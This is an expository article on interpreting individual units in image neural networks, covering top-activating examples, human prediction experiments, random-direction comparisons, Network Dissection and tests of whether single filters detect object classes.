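- **Similar sentences have similar activations.** If a question about a song ranks first for some unit, other questions about songs will probably rank just below it, even if the unit has nothing in particular to do with songs.
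- **People find patterns too easily.** One person reported a pattern in 56% of the sets, while another reported more patterns than there were sets.

Some words became steadily more frequent in all four collections as a unit's activation increased, which suggests that some concepts do have a consistent direction in BERT's activations, though the top sentences were a poor guide to these concepts.

BERT processes text, and its last layer may differ from a convolutional layer in important ways. The second reason could easily apply to image networks, though, because two photographs of dogs produce similar activations in many units. Some direct evidence comes from Dipani and Ratan Murty, who found very different face, body and scene units depending on which standard image set they used. The obvious precaution is to rank images from several unrelated collections and check whether the interpretation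 holds in each.

### Predicting which image a unit prefers

If top-activating examples help people understand a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with feature maps from GoogLeNet, another network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a map and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the map's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

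The example images were photographs in one condition and synthetic images, computed by a later version of the optimal stimulus method, in another. The ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and little more often than chance without any examples. They also gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. These results surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a baseline.

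A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the result and varied the conditions. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, the scores were 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. Participants who were familiar with such networks did no better than the others. Scores also did not differ significantly between feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret and randomly chosen ones. This partly answers the worry about hand-picked displays such as R-CNN's, at least for this task.

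Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that we mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. A more serious limitation is that every test image came from an extreme of the map's range. In the example with dogs and wheels, a participant who thought the unit detected dogs would get every question right and never learn about the wheels.

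Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a much larger version of this experiment in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 crowd workers about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. People shown photographs as examples scored about 80% for every network. Neither larger networks nor more training images made units easier to understand, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network.

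When the researchers used test images with less extreme activations, however, the scores fell sharply. The 80% figure therefore describes how well people can tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. People are much worse at predicting its responses between these extremes, where most images lie.

Synthetic images have improved since then. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 participants found the new method's images easier to understand than those of earlier methods. In one test, people judged how well a unit's synthetic images matched its top-activating photographs. This test treats the photographs as the correct answer, so a synthetic image couldn't score well by showing something absent from the photographs.

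### Predicting which part matters

Supporters of synthetic images also argued that a computed image can, in principle, leave out things that only appear alongside what a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph.

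The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a feature map in GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would again be right 50% of the time. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and also did the task themselves as experts.

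| Examples shown to crowd workers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other variants | 66–67% |

People could answer 60% of the questions correctly without knowing anything about the unit, perhaps because they assumed that it responded to the most prominent object. The examples raised this by only about seven percentage points. The variant that blurred everything in a photograph except the most important patch helped no more than the others.

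*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the rate of correct predictions with it minus the rate without it. Top-activating photographs raised the rate by roughly 40 points in the original experiment, where people chose between two different photographs, but by only six or seven here. The photographs help people recognize what kind of image excites a unit, but hardly help them tell which part of the image is responsible.

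### What the newest experiments change

Human experiments are expensive, so researchers have begun to automate them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Its scores correlated with people's, and the differences between networks came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automatic scores for how clear the common theme of a unit's examples is and whether they contain several distinct themes. Its developers ran user studies to compare the scores with human judgements. Automatic scores make it possible to check every unit in a network, but they can only reflect the examples they are computed from.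 The unit that responds to dogs and wheels would get an excellent score for clarity if only its top 16 examples were used.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the experiments with people. They repeated the task for two of the networks from 2023, but replaced the most strongly activating photographs with ones ranked 25,000th of 50,000. These reveal little about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other. The weakly activating examples were still on the screen, and participants could use them to rule out one of the two answers without knowing what the unit responded to.

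This means the earlier scores overstate how well people understood the units. Colin and colleagues argue that it also changes which network is easier to interpret, because ResNet-50 had the higher raw score but ViT-B/32 gained more over its own baseline. That conclusion depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Suppose people recognize the answer in a share k of trials and otherwise do as well as in the control experiment, where they score b. Their overall score is then s = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (s − b)/(1 − b).

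| Network | Original score (s) | Control score (b) | Difference | Share truly recognized (k) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points | 58% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points | 57% |

With this correction, the two networks are practically equal, as the 2023 study found. People recognized the answer in a little under 60% of the trials, well below 80%. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images probably still holds, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

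To avoid this problem, Colin and colleagues designed two tests that have no wrong image to rule out. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the response. In the other, they describe in their own words what excites the network. The tests use directions, which are weighted combinations of units, because the researchers considered single units too often polysemantic. Besides the nine top photographs, people see a synthetic image and a map for each photograph of where the response occurs.

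With this extra help, people did fairly well at locating the response. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median scores for six networks ranged from 71 to 86. Networks whose responses were concentrated in small areas of the image scored higher on both locating and describing. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six networks, but it fits the earlier difficulty of telling which part of a region matters.

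Participants' confidence did not track the scores. Of the six networks, DINOv2, which was trained without labels, had the lowest score for locating the response and the least agreement between different people's descriptions of the same direction. Yet participants' average confidence in their descriptions was highest for DINOv2.

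## Whether single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units

If the photographs that most activate a unit all show dogs, this is evidence that training turned that particular unit into a dog detector only if an arbitrary weighted combination of units in the same layer would not give an equally consistent set. A layer of 256 units has infinitely many such combinations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units with random combinations. Szegedy's co-authors included Rob Fergus, co-inventor of the deconvnet pictures, and Dumitru Erhan, who had introduced activation maximization.

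The second half of Szegedy and colleagues' paper is about adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after changes so slight that a person hardly notices them. The Google network with the cat-face unit appears only in this half of the results. They added a car classifier to the network's top layer and found tiny changes to photographs of cars that made the classifier fail to recognize the cars. They did not report the random-direction comparison for this network, so we don't know whether a random mixture of its units would have given an equally convincing row of cats.

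### Rows of digits and photographs

We can treat the activations of a layer with n units as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. According to Szegedy and colleagues, researchers who inspected single units were assuming that these axes are a "distinguished basis", meaning that they are better suited to extracting meaning than other axes. The assumption was natural in older computer vision, where people designed each feature and knew, for example, that it measured colour, but nobody designs the units of a trained network.

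The usual search for a unit's top image is

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all images x in a collection I.

Here φ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in the layer, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which in this case gives the activation of unit i. The other search replaces eᵢ with a list of random numbers, v:

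x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over the same images.

For an image with activations (2, 0, 5), the third unit's value is 5, and the value along the direction v = (0.6, −0.5, 0.6) is 1.2 + 0 + 3 = 4.2. Szegedy and colleagues ranked images by each kind of value, using images the network had not trained on, and printed several of the highest-ranked ones from each search in a row.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" first examines a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It shows four rows of images that strongly activate single units and four rows that strongly activate random directions. It describes one unit as sensitive to a diagonal straight stroke and one random direction as sensitive to a loop at the lower left. It then repeats the comparison with AlexNet and ImageNet's validation photographs. In both networks, the rows for units and for random directions seemed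 meaningful. The paper concludes that "the natural basis is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer, and that the layer's meaning lies mostly in the whole space of activations.

The evidence for this was a few rows of images that the researchers judged by eye. They didn't count how many units and how many random directions gave a coherent row, or have the rows rated by people who didn't know which came from units. Some of their descriptions, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" for one unit, were loose enough to fit many digits. The rows do show that random directions can look meaningful, but showing that they do so as often as units would require comparing the two rates. Bolukbasi and colleagues later made that comparison for BERT and found the rates about equal.

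### Why a random direction can give a coherent row

Suppose a layer has only two units and its activations for the photographs form three tight groups. All the dog photographs lie within 0.3 of (9, 4), all the flowers within 0.3 of (4, 9), and all the cars within 0.3 of (1, 1). The table gives the value at the centre of each group for the two units and for three other directions.

| Direction | Dogs | Flowers | Cars | Top images |
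| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1: (1, 0) | 9 | 4 | 1 | Dogs |
| Unit 2: (0, 1) | 4 | 9 | 1 | Flowers |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 9.6 | 8.6 | 1.4 | Dogs |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −2.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 | Flowers |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | −9.6 | −8.6 | −1.4 | Cars |

All these directions have length 1, so moving a point by 0.3 changes its value by at most 0.3. In the direction (0.8, 0.6), every dog scores at least 9.3 and every flower at most 8.9, so the top images are all dogs. A row can mix two groups only if its direction lies within about five degrees of a direction in which those groups tie for first place. About 7% of all directions meet this condition. The other 93% give a coherent row, although neither the network's training nor the researcher selected them to represent anything.

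Real layers have hundreds of units and many overlapping groups of images, but the top images for a random combination of units still tend to look alike whenever similar images have similar activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the same argument about sentences in BERT. The late layers of a classifier do group similar images, as Donahue and colleagues' maps of AlexNet's sixth layer showed. A coherent row of top images is therefore evidence that the layer groups similar images, but it doesn't by itself show that the unit is special.

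### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

To find out whether units are special, one needs a measure that uses more than the top few images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels that show it. The method scores a layer as follows:

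1. For each unit, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
2. Enlarge the unit's feature maps to the size of the images and mark the areas above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled with the concept by the area that is either. This ratio is called intersection over union.
4. Assign the unit to the concept with the highest ratio, provided that it is above 0.04.
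5. Count the different concepts that have at least one unit. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors.

A ratio of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the marked area and the concept's area are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

Bau and colleagues applied this measure to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset of 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene. They then multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new axis was a random mixture of all 256 units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and by less when they rotated the axes only part of the way. If meaningful directions were common everywhere in the space, the new axes would have matched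 about as many concepts as before, though different ones.

A rotation Q preserves the distances between the images' activations and can be undone exactly. If the upper layers compute g from the original activations f(x), they can compute the same answer from the rotated activations Qf(x), because g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). The drop therefore can't be due to lost information.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, also tests whether a network can learn from rotated activations. The researchers froze an AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the upper ones, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks, one trained on a newer set of scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors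 fell in both, though less in the ImageNet network, which had fewer to begin with.

The method can recognize only the concepts in its collection, so a rotated axis that responded consistently to something unlabelled would count as a failure. Colin and colleagues object that matching a labelled concept is not the same as being understandable to people. An 80% drop in unique detectors also doesn't mean that 80% fewer axes match a concept, because many rotated axes could match the same few concepts.

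### Whether the two results conflict

The two groups measured different things, so their observations are compatible. In the extended version, the top patches for the rotated axis that best matched heads looked highly consistent, but across the whole collection that axis overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

Suppose unit A's activations are spread evenly between 5 and 10 for 100 photographs of beds, and unit B's are spread evenly between 4 and 8 for 100 photographs of lamps. Each unit gives 0 for the other group. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new axes rank images by A + B and by A − B.

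On the first new axis, 40 beds score above 8 and rank ahead of every lamp, so a row of the top 16 images would show only beds. But a threshold of 5, low enough to include all the beds, would also include 75 lamps. On the second new axis, the beds score above zero and the lamps below it, so the top row again shows beds. Both rows look as coherent as before, but the first axis is now a poor detector and neither axis detects lamps, so the number of unique detectors has dropped from two to one.

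Bau and colleagues' result contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that unit axes are no better than random ones. The ImageNet replication makes it unlikely that the training photographs explain the disagreement. The choice of layer might still contribute, since Szegedy and colleagues were concerned with a network's last feature layer, whereas the rotation experiment used the last convolutional layer, which has fully connected layers above it.

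Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) wrote in *Feature Visualization* that their experience was consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than units did. However, they gave no count, and they hand-picked interpretable examples of random directions to display.

### Deleting units and random directions

A direction could match a concept even if the network makes little use of that direction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore deleted units one at a time and measured the effect on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

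To delete a random direction, they rotated the layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated it back. They compared the largest drop in accuracy that each deletion caused in any class. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, the drops were larger for units than for random directions. With 365 classes, the largest drop will usually be above zero by chance, but this applies to random directions too. Deleting a unit also lowered overall accuracy more than deleting a random direction, though the difference was tiny. The deletion results are better evidence that unit axes are special than a count of matching concepts, because they don't depend on a list of concept labels.

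### Whether different networks learn the same axes

Another approach doesn't use concepts. If the unit axes were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect two networks trained from different random initial weights to end up with the same ones. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of networks on ImageNet and matched each unit in one network with a unit in the other to make the matched units' responses as similar as possible. Then they randomly rotated one network's activations and repeated the matching. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation between matched units across the layers of each network.

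| Network | Original axes | After rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation almost always lowered the correlation, although in one ResNet-50 layer the scores with and without rotation differed by less than 3%. The networks were most similar in their early layers and least similar in the deep ones, where researchers had found units that responded to dogs and faces.

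Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across networks with different designs and training goals, and between such networks and the brain. This consistency seems weaker in language models. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models and found that their unit axes agreed slightly better than random ones (an average correlation between models of 0.27 against 0.25), but much less well than the best axes a computer search could find. They report that unit axes in vision networks come much closer to the best possible ones. They also stress that an axis can recur across networks without standing for a single concept.

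### Why training might favour the unit axes

A likely reason is that operations such as rectification act on each unit separately. Rectifying the activations (3, −4) gives (3, 0). Rotating them by 90 degrees first gives (4, 3), which rectification leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −4). The result depends on the axes along which the network rectifies, so training can make some axes more useful than others. Bau and colleagues' rotation did not change the result because they applied it to the finished activations and could reverse it before the next layer.

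*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment. When networks were trained with new activation functions that single out other axes, their activations clustered around those axes rather than around the units.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks to classify small photographs. They also trained them either to match the axes of one layer in a reference network or to avoid them. The networks that matched the reference classified more accurately, whichever layer was used, and the advantage grew with depth. However, the measure of agreement also reflects how a layer as a whole arranges the images, so the networks that had to avoid the reference may have done worse because they lost a useful arrangement as well as its axes.

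### Whether other axes are better still

Units that are more meaningful than random directions might still be less meaningful than directions chosen with some care. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) argue that the natural axes of a network are not its units but its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They followed ResNet-50 networks through training on ImageNet. The components with the most variance were almost complete after one pass through the images, while others kept changing until the end. Single units showed no such order. But a direction can develop early without matching anything a person would recognize, so this result is more relevant to how networks learn than to what their units mean.

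Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for more meaningful directions. They used K-means to group images by their activations in an early layer of a ResNet-50, and took one direction from each group. A program measured how similar the top five images for each direction looked. These 256 directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units.

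This comparison favours the directions from K-means, for the same reason that random directions can give coherent rows. K-means groups images with similar activations, so a direction that points towards a group is almost certain to have similar top images. Klindt and colleagues also had a program do the two-image task from Borowski and colleagues' experiments. The program did better with the K-means directions than with the units, even when the new images were less extreme.

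## The 2014 search for units that detect one object class

A unit can be more meaningful than a random direction and still miss most of the objects it seems to detect. Agrawal and colleagues therefore measured how well single units separate one object class from others. They did so partly because earlier visualizations had suggested that networks might consist mainly of grandmother cells.

Some older computer vision systems described an image by many small local features, none of which revealed much about the class by itself. Others searched for larger patches that each identified a class reliably. Agrawal and colleagues compared the small features to a distributed code and the larger patches to grandmother cells, and asked which of the two the middle layers of a network resemble.

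### What a class detector has to do

Agrawal and colleagues required a cat detector to have both high precision and high recall, because a unit's ten top images can all show cats even if the unit misses most other cats. They scored units by average precision.

Gale and colleagues later found a unit in AlexNet's sixth layer for which 59 of the 60 most strongly activating images showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in their collection, and 72 of the monarch images didn't activate the unit at all. The collection included only images that AlexNet had classified correctly, so the network evidently recognized those 72 butterflies without this unit. The best of the 5,210 units they examined in the last three hidden layers responded more strongly to 8% of a class's images than to any image from another class.

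Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring how well a label fits a unit. They damaged correct labels by removing half the positive examples at random or by adding an equal number of wrong ones, and checked whether each score fell. A score based only on the unit's strongest responses never fell when they added wrong examples, because the top images still had the label. With such a score, "animal" does as well as "pet" for a unit that responds only to dogs and cats. Average precision fell for about 99% of units in the first test and 96% in the second. Average precision failed only for idealized units whose concept appeared in half of all images, and none of Agrawal and colleagues' classes is that common.

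### Testing 256 filters on 20 classes

Agrawal and colleagues used two versions of AlexNet, one trained only on ImageNet and one trained further on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007. They ran the labelled object boxes through the network and recorded the output of the fifth layer, which has 256 filters and a 6 by 6 grid of positions. For each filter they kept only the highest of the 36 values, so each box had one number per filter. This discards the position of the response but little information about the class. In a related test on whole images, the same step lowered mean average precision only from 65.6% to 62.5%.

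For every class, they ranked the boxes by each filter's response and computed the filter's average precision. If a class has a detector, that filter should have the highest average precision. They plotted precision against recall for the five best filters in each class, with a random filter for comparison.

For most classes, precision dropped sharply even at modest recall. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had filters that Agrawal and colleagues considered similar to grandmother cells. They didn't set a minimum score for counting a filter as a detector, so the number of detectors depends on how one reads the precision-recall curves.

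The person filter is less impressive than it looks, because people are so common in this collection. Of the 12,608 labelled objects in the training and validation images, 4,690 are people (Everingham and Winn, 2007, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*), so a filter unrelated to people would have an average precision of about 0.37 for that class. The equivalent figure for cats is only 0.03, because just 376 of the objects are cats.

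Using labelled boxes also raises precision in one way and lowers it in another. Every box contains an object from one of the 20 classes, so the test doesn't measure how often a cat filter responds to grass, walls or furniture outside those classes. But a box around a cyclist usually includes part of the bicycle, so even a perfect bicycle filter would lose precision by responding to it.

### How many filters a class needs

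In the second experiment, Agrawal and colleagues counted how many filters it takes to recognize each class. They first trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters. It computes the score

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₅₆a₂₅₆ + b,

where aᵢ is the response of filter i, wᵢ is its learned weight, and b is a constant. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign. Then they trained a new classifier on only the top filter, another on the top two, and so on in steps up to all 256. The table shows how many filters were needed for 50% and 90% of the average precision that the full set achieved.

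| Class | 50%, ImageNet training only | 90%, ImageNet training only | 50%, after further training | 90%, after further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 | 3 | 35 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 1 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 15 | 80 |

When the network was trained only on ImageNet, the median class needed 40 filters to reach 90% of full performance. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the fifth layer has grandmother-like filters for only a few classes and represents the rest with a distributed code.

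Person is the only class in the original network for which a single filter reached half of full performance. This threshold is easy to reach for people, because average precision can't exceed 1, so half of full performance is at most 0.5, and a filter unrelated to people would already score about 0.37. Reaching half of full performance for cats with two filters is more remarkable, because the chance level for cats is 0.03.

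The results were different in the seventh layer, which has 4,096 units and is the last before the output. In the original network, 7 of the 20 classes reached 50% with one unit, and half needed 35 units or fewer for 90%. After further training on the 20 classes, 18 reached 50% with one unit, and half needed 7 or fewer for 90%. The conclusion that the code is mostly distributed therefore fits the fifth layer better than the last hidden layer of a network trained on the tested classes.

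### Why the counts are upper bounds

Each count is a sufficient number of filters, but a smaller set might also be enough. Ranking by weight may miss the best set, because a filter's weight depends on which other filters are available.

Suppose filters A and B respond almost identically to cats, and either one alone would reach 50%. Training a linear classifier of this kind usually penalizes the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if A and B each get a weight of 0.5, but 1 if A gets the full weight of 1, so training splits the weight between them. A less useful filter C with a weight of 0.6 then ranks first. The classifier with only C falls short of 50% and the one with C and A reaches it, so the count is 2 even though A alone would have been enough.

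The weights also depend on the scale of the responses. A filter whose activations are ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Agrawal and colleagues tried only certain numbers of filters, with none between 50 and 80, so the count of 80 for birds means that somewhere between 51 and 80 of the top-ranked filters were needed.

This might explain why the two experiments seem to conflict. Cats had a grandmother-like filter in the first experiment but needed two filters to reach 50% in the second. The filter with the highest average precision may not have had the largest weight.

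*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes several checks for this problem in language models. One is to count how many of the selected units have a highly correlated partner outside the selection. If more than about 30% do, other sets of units may predict well too. Agrawal and colleagues reported no such check.

The uncertainty about the counts doesn't undermine the main finding. The first experiment scored every filter separately, without using the weights, and for most classes even the best filter was a poor detector.

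### Detectors for things outside the 20 classes

A unit that detects all 20 PASCAL classes poorly may still detect something else well. For example, the R-CNN display of top-ranked image regions included a fifth-layer unit that responded to text, which isn't a PASCAL class. Even if this unit detected text perfectly, it would probably score close to chance for every class in the test.

Parts of objects raise a similar problem, because a perfect wheel detector would score as a poor bicycle detector and a mediocre car detector in the experiment. If every car, bus, bicycle and motorbike in the collection had a visible wheel, a filter that responded equally to every box with a wheel and to nothing else would respond to 1,250 + 229 + 353 + 339 = 2,171 boxes, by Everingham and Winn's counts. Its recall for bicycles would be perfect, but its precision would be only 353/2,171, or 16%. Its precision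 for cars would be 58%.

The opposite problem arises with broad classes. ImageNet has separate labels for many kinds of birds, so the network might have one filter for parrots and another for ducks. Each could be precise but would miss most birds, so a classifier for "bird" would need many of them. A classifier that needs many filters could therefore be combining narrow detectors or filters that mean little individually.

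*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) reports a direct test of whether filters detect parts of objects, using images with labelled parts. The researchers helped the filters in several ways and also tried combinations of filters, but counted only 34 of 105 parts as having emerged in the network. A test limited to whole objects therefore misses some part detectors, though most of the parts in this study had no detector.

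*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) extended the counting experiment to 1,189 concepts, including scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. It used the same layer of AlexNet and the same ranking by weight. For 88% of the concepts, a classifier using all the filters was at least as accurate as one using the best single filter. Most of the exceptions had very few training examples, so a classifier with many weights could easily learn accidental patterns. Accuracy stopped improving at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. So the need for several filters is not limited to the PASCAL classes.

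Fong and Vedaldi also used the filters to mark where in an image a concept appears. For many images containing a dog or a train, the best single filter marked no part of the object, often because its activation never passed the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues had warned about this failure of recall.

### Overlap between classes

To see whether different classes use the same filters, Agrawal and colleagues took the 50 most discriminative filters for each class and counted how many each pair of classes shared. Two random sets of 50 from the 256 filters would have 19.5% of their filters in common on average. The researchers found little overlap, though related classes were more likely to share filters, and took this as further evidence of a distributed code.

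Low overlap between the units for different classes doesn't favour a distributed code over specialized filters, because one would also expect it if each class had its own group of dedicated detectors. In a distributed code, classes can share many units, just as the cell for wrinkles in Gross's illustration responds to several old women.

The length of the lists also limits what the overlap can show, because the average overlap could never be far below the 19.5% expected by chance. Twenty lists of 50 filters have 1,000 places for only 256 filters, so each filter appears on about four lists on average. Even if the filters were spread as evenly as possible, two classes would share an average of 7.7 of their 50 filters, or about 15%.

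Filters on the same list don't necessarily respond to the same class. If the lists are based on the absolute size of the weights, they include filters with large negative weights. A wheel filter could be on the list for cats because its activity is evidence against a cat. If two filters are nearly identical, one class's list may include only the first and another's only the second, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is.

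Fong and Vedaldi found clearer signs that concepts share filters. One fifth-layer filter seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In every layer, some filters were the best single filter for many concepts, while a substantial fraction were not the best for any.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied sharing between classes in a newer type of image network, a vision transformer, without relying on a separate classifier's weights. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes (mostly single activations) that could approximately reproduce the network's own decisions about the class when every other node was held at its average value. These sets contained 15% of the network's 74,160 nodes on average, but this depends heavily on the search settings. As in AlexNet, related classes shared more than unrelated ones. But 2.66% of all nodes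 belonged to at least 90% of the sets, about 14 times as many as with random sets of the same sizes.

Agrawal and colleagues' experiments include better evidence for a distributed code than the overlap. They replaced every positive response with 1, so that a classifier's input showed which filters had responded but not how strongly. On whole images, mean average precision fell from 65.6% to 60.8% in the fifth layer, and by less than half a point in the sixth and seventh. Most of the information about the class was therefore in the combination of active filters, which top-activating examples don't show.

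*Convergent Learning* (2015) compared the units of several separately trained networks and described the code as a mix of single-unit codes and "slightly, but not fully, distributed codes". This fits the counts for AlexNet's fifth layer, where most classes needed far more than one filter but far fewer than all 256.

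## Object-detecting units in a network trained on scenes

Szegedy and colleagues, and later Agrawal and colleagues, studied networks trained on photographs of objects, and both groups suggested that these networks use a distributed code. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) instead studied a network trained to recognize places, such as bedrooms and art galleries, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, first posted in 2014.

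Scenes are a good choice for studying what units detect because their parts are mostly objects. A bedroom contains a bed, a lamp and a side table, so if a network divides scenes into useful parts, people should be able to name many of them. It is harder to say what parts a network would divide an object into. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, but many other divisions might work just as well for recognition, and most of them have no name.

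Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same design as AlexNet. One was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 object categories, and the other on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, without labels for the objects in them. The scene network classified 50.0% of test scenes correctly, compared with 40.8% for a linear classifier using the object network's features.

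The two networks differed mainly in their later layers. The researchers ran about 200,000 photographs through both networks, roughly half showing objects and half showing scenes, and found the 100 that activated each layer most. In the second pooling layer, object photographs made up 55% of the 100 for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In the seventh layer, the figures were 78% and 24%.

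### Which objects the scene network relies on

Before looking at single units, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the scene network's answers depended on objects. They used photographs in which people had outlined and named every object. From each photograph, they repeatedly removed whichever segment lowered the correct scene's score the least, until the network misclassified the image. The remaining segments were roughly the minimum needed to classify the scene correctly.

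| Scene | Objects that most often remained |
| --- | --- |
| Bedroom | Bed (87%), wall (28%), window (21%) |
| Art gallery | Paintings (81%), pictures (58%) |
| Amusement park | Carousel (75%), ride (64%), roller coaster (50%) |
| Bookstore | Bookcase (96%), books (68%), shelves (67%) |

Beds may have remained so often partly because they are large, but walls are large too and usually disappeared. The network therefore seems to recognize bedrooms mainly by their beds. It could do so with a single bed unit or with a pattern across the whole layer. This test can't show which, because it doesn't examine units separately.

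### Measuring the receptive field

To find out what a unit responds to, one needs to know which part of a photograph matters to it. R-CNN's display outlined the theoretical receptive field, which is 195 pixels across in the last pooling layer and covers most of the image. Zhou and colleagues measured the area that actually affects each unit:

1. Find the photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each photograph, each with a patch of 11 by 11 random pixels in a different place. The patches lie on a grid with steps of 3 pixels.
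3. Run every copy through the network and record how much the unit's activation changes. This gives a map of the photograph in which the important places have high values.
4. Shift each map so that the position of the unit's strongest response is at the centre, and average the maps.

The re-centring is necessary because a unit in a convolutional layer can respond anywhere in the image. Without it, a lamp on the left of one photograph and a lamp on the right of another would average to a wide blur.

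| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

A square 72 pixels wide has about 14% of the area of one 195 pixels wide. The units in the last pooling layer had a spread of about 20 pixels around the average.

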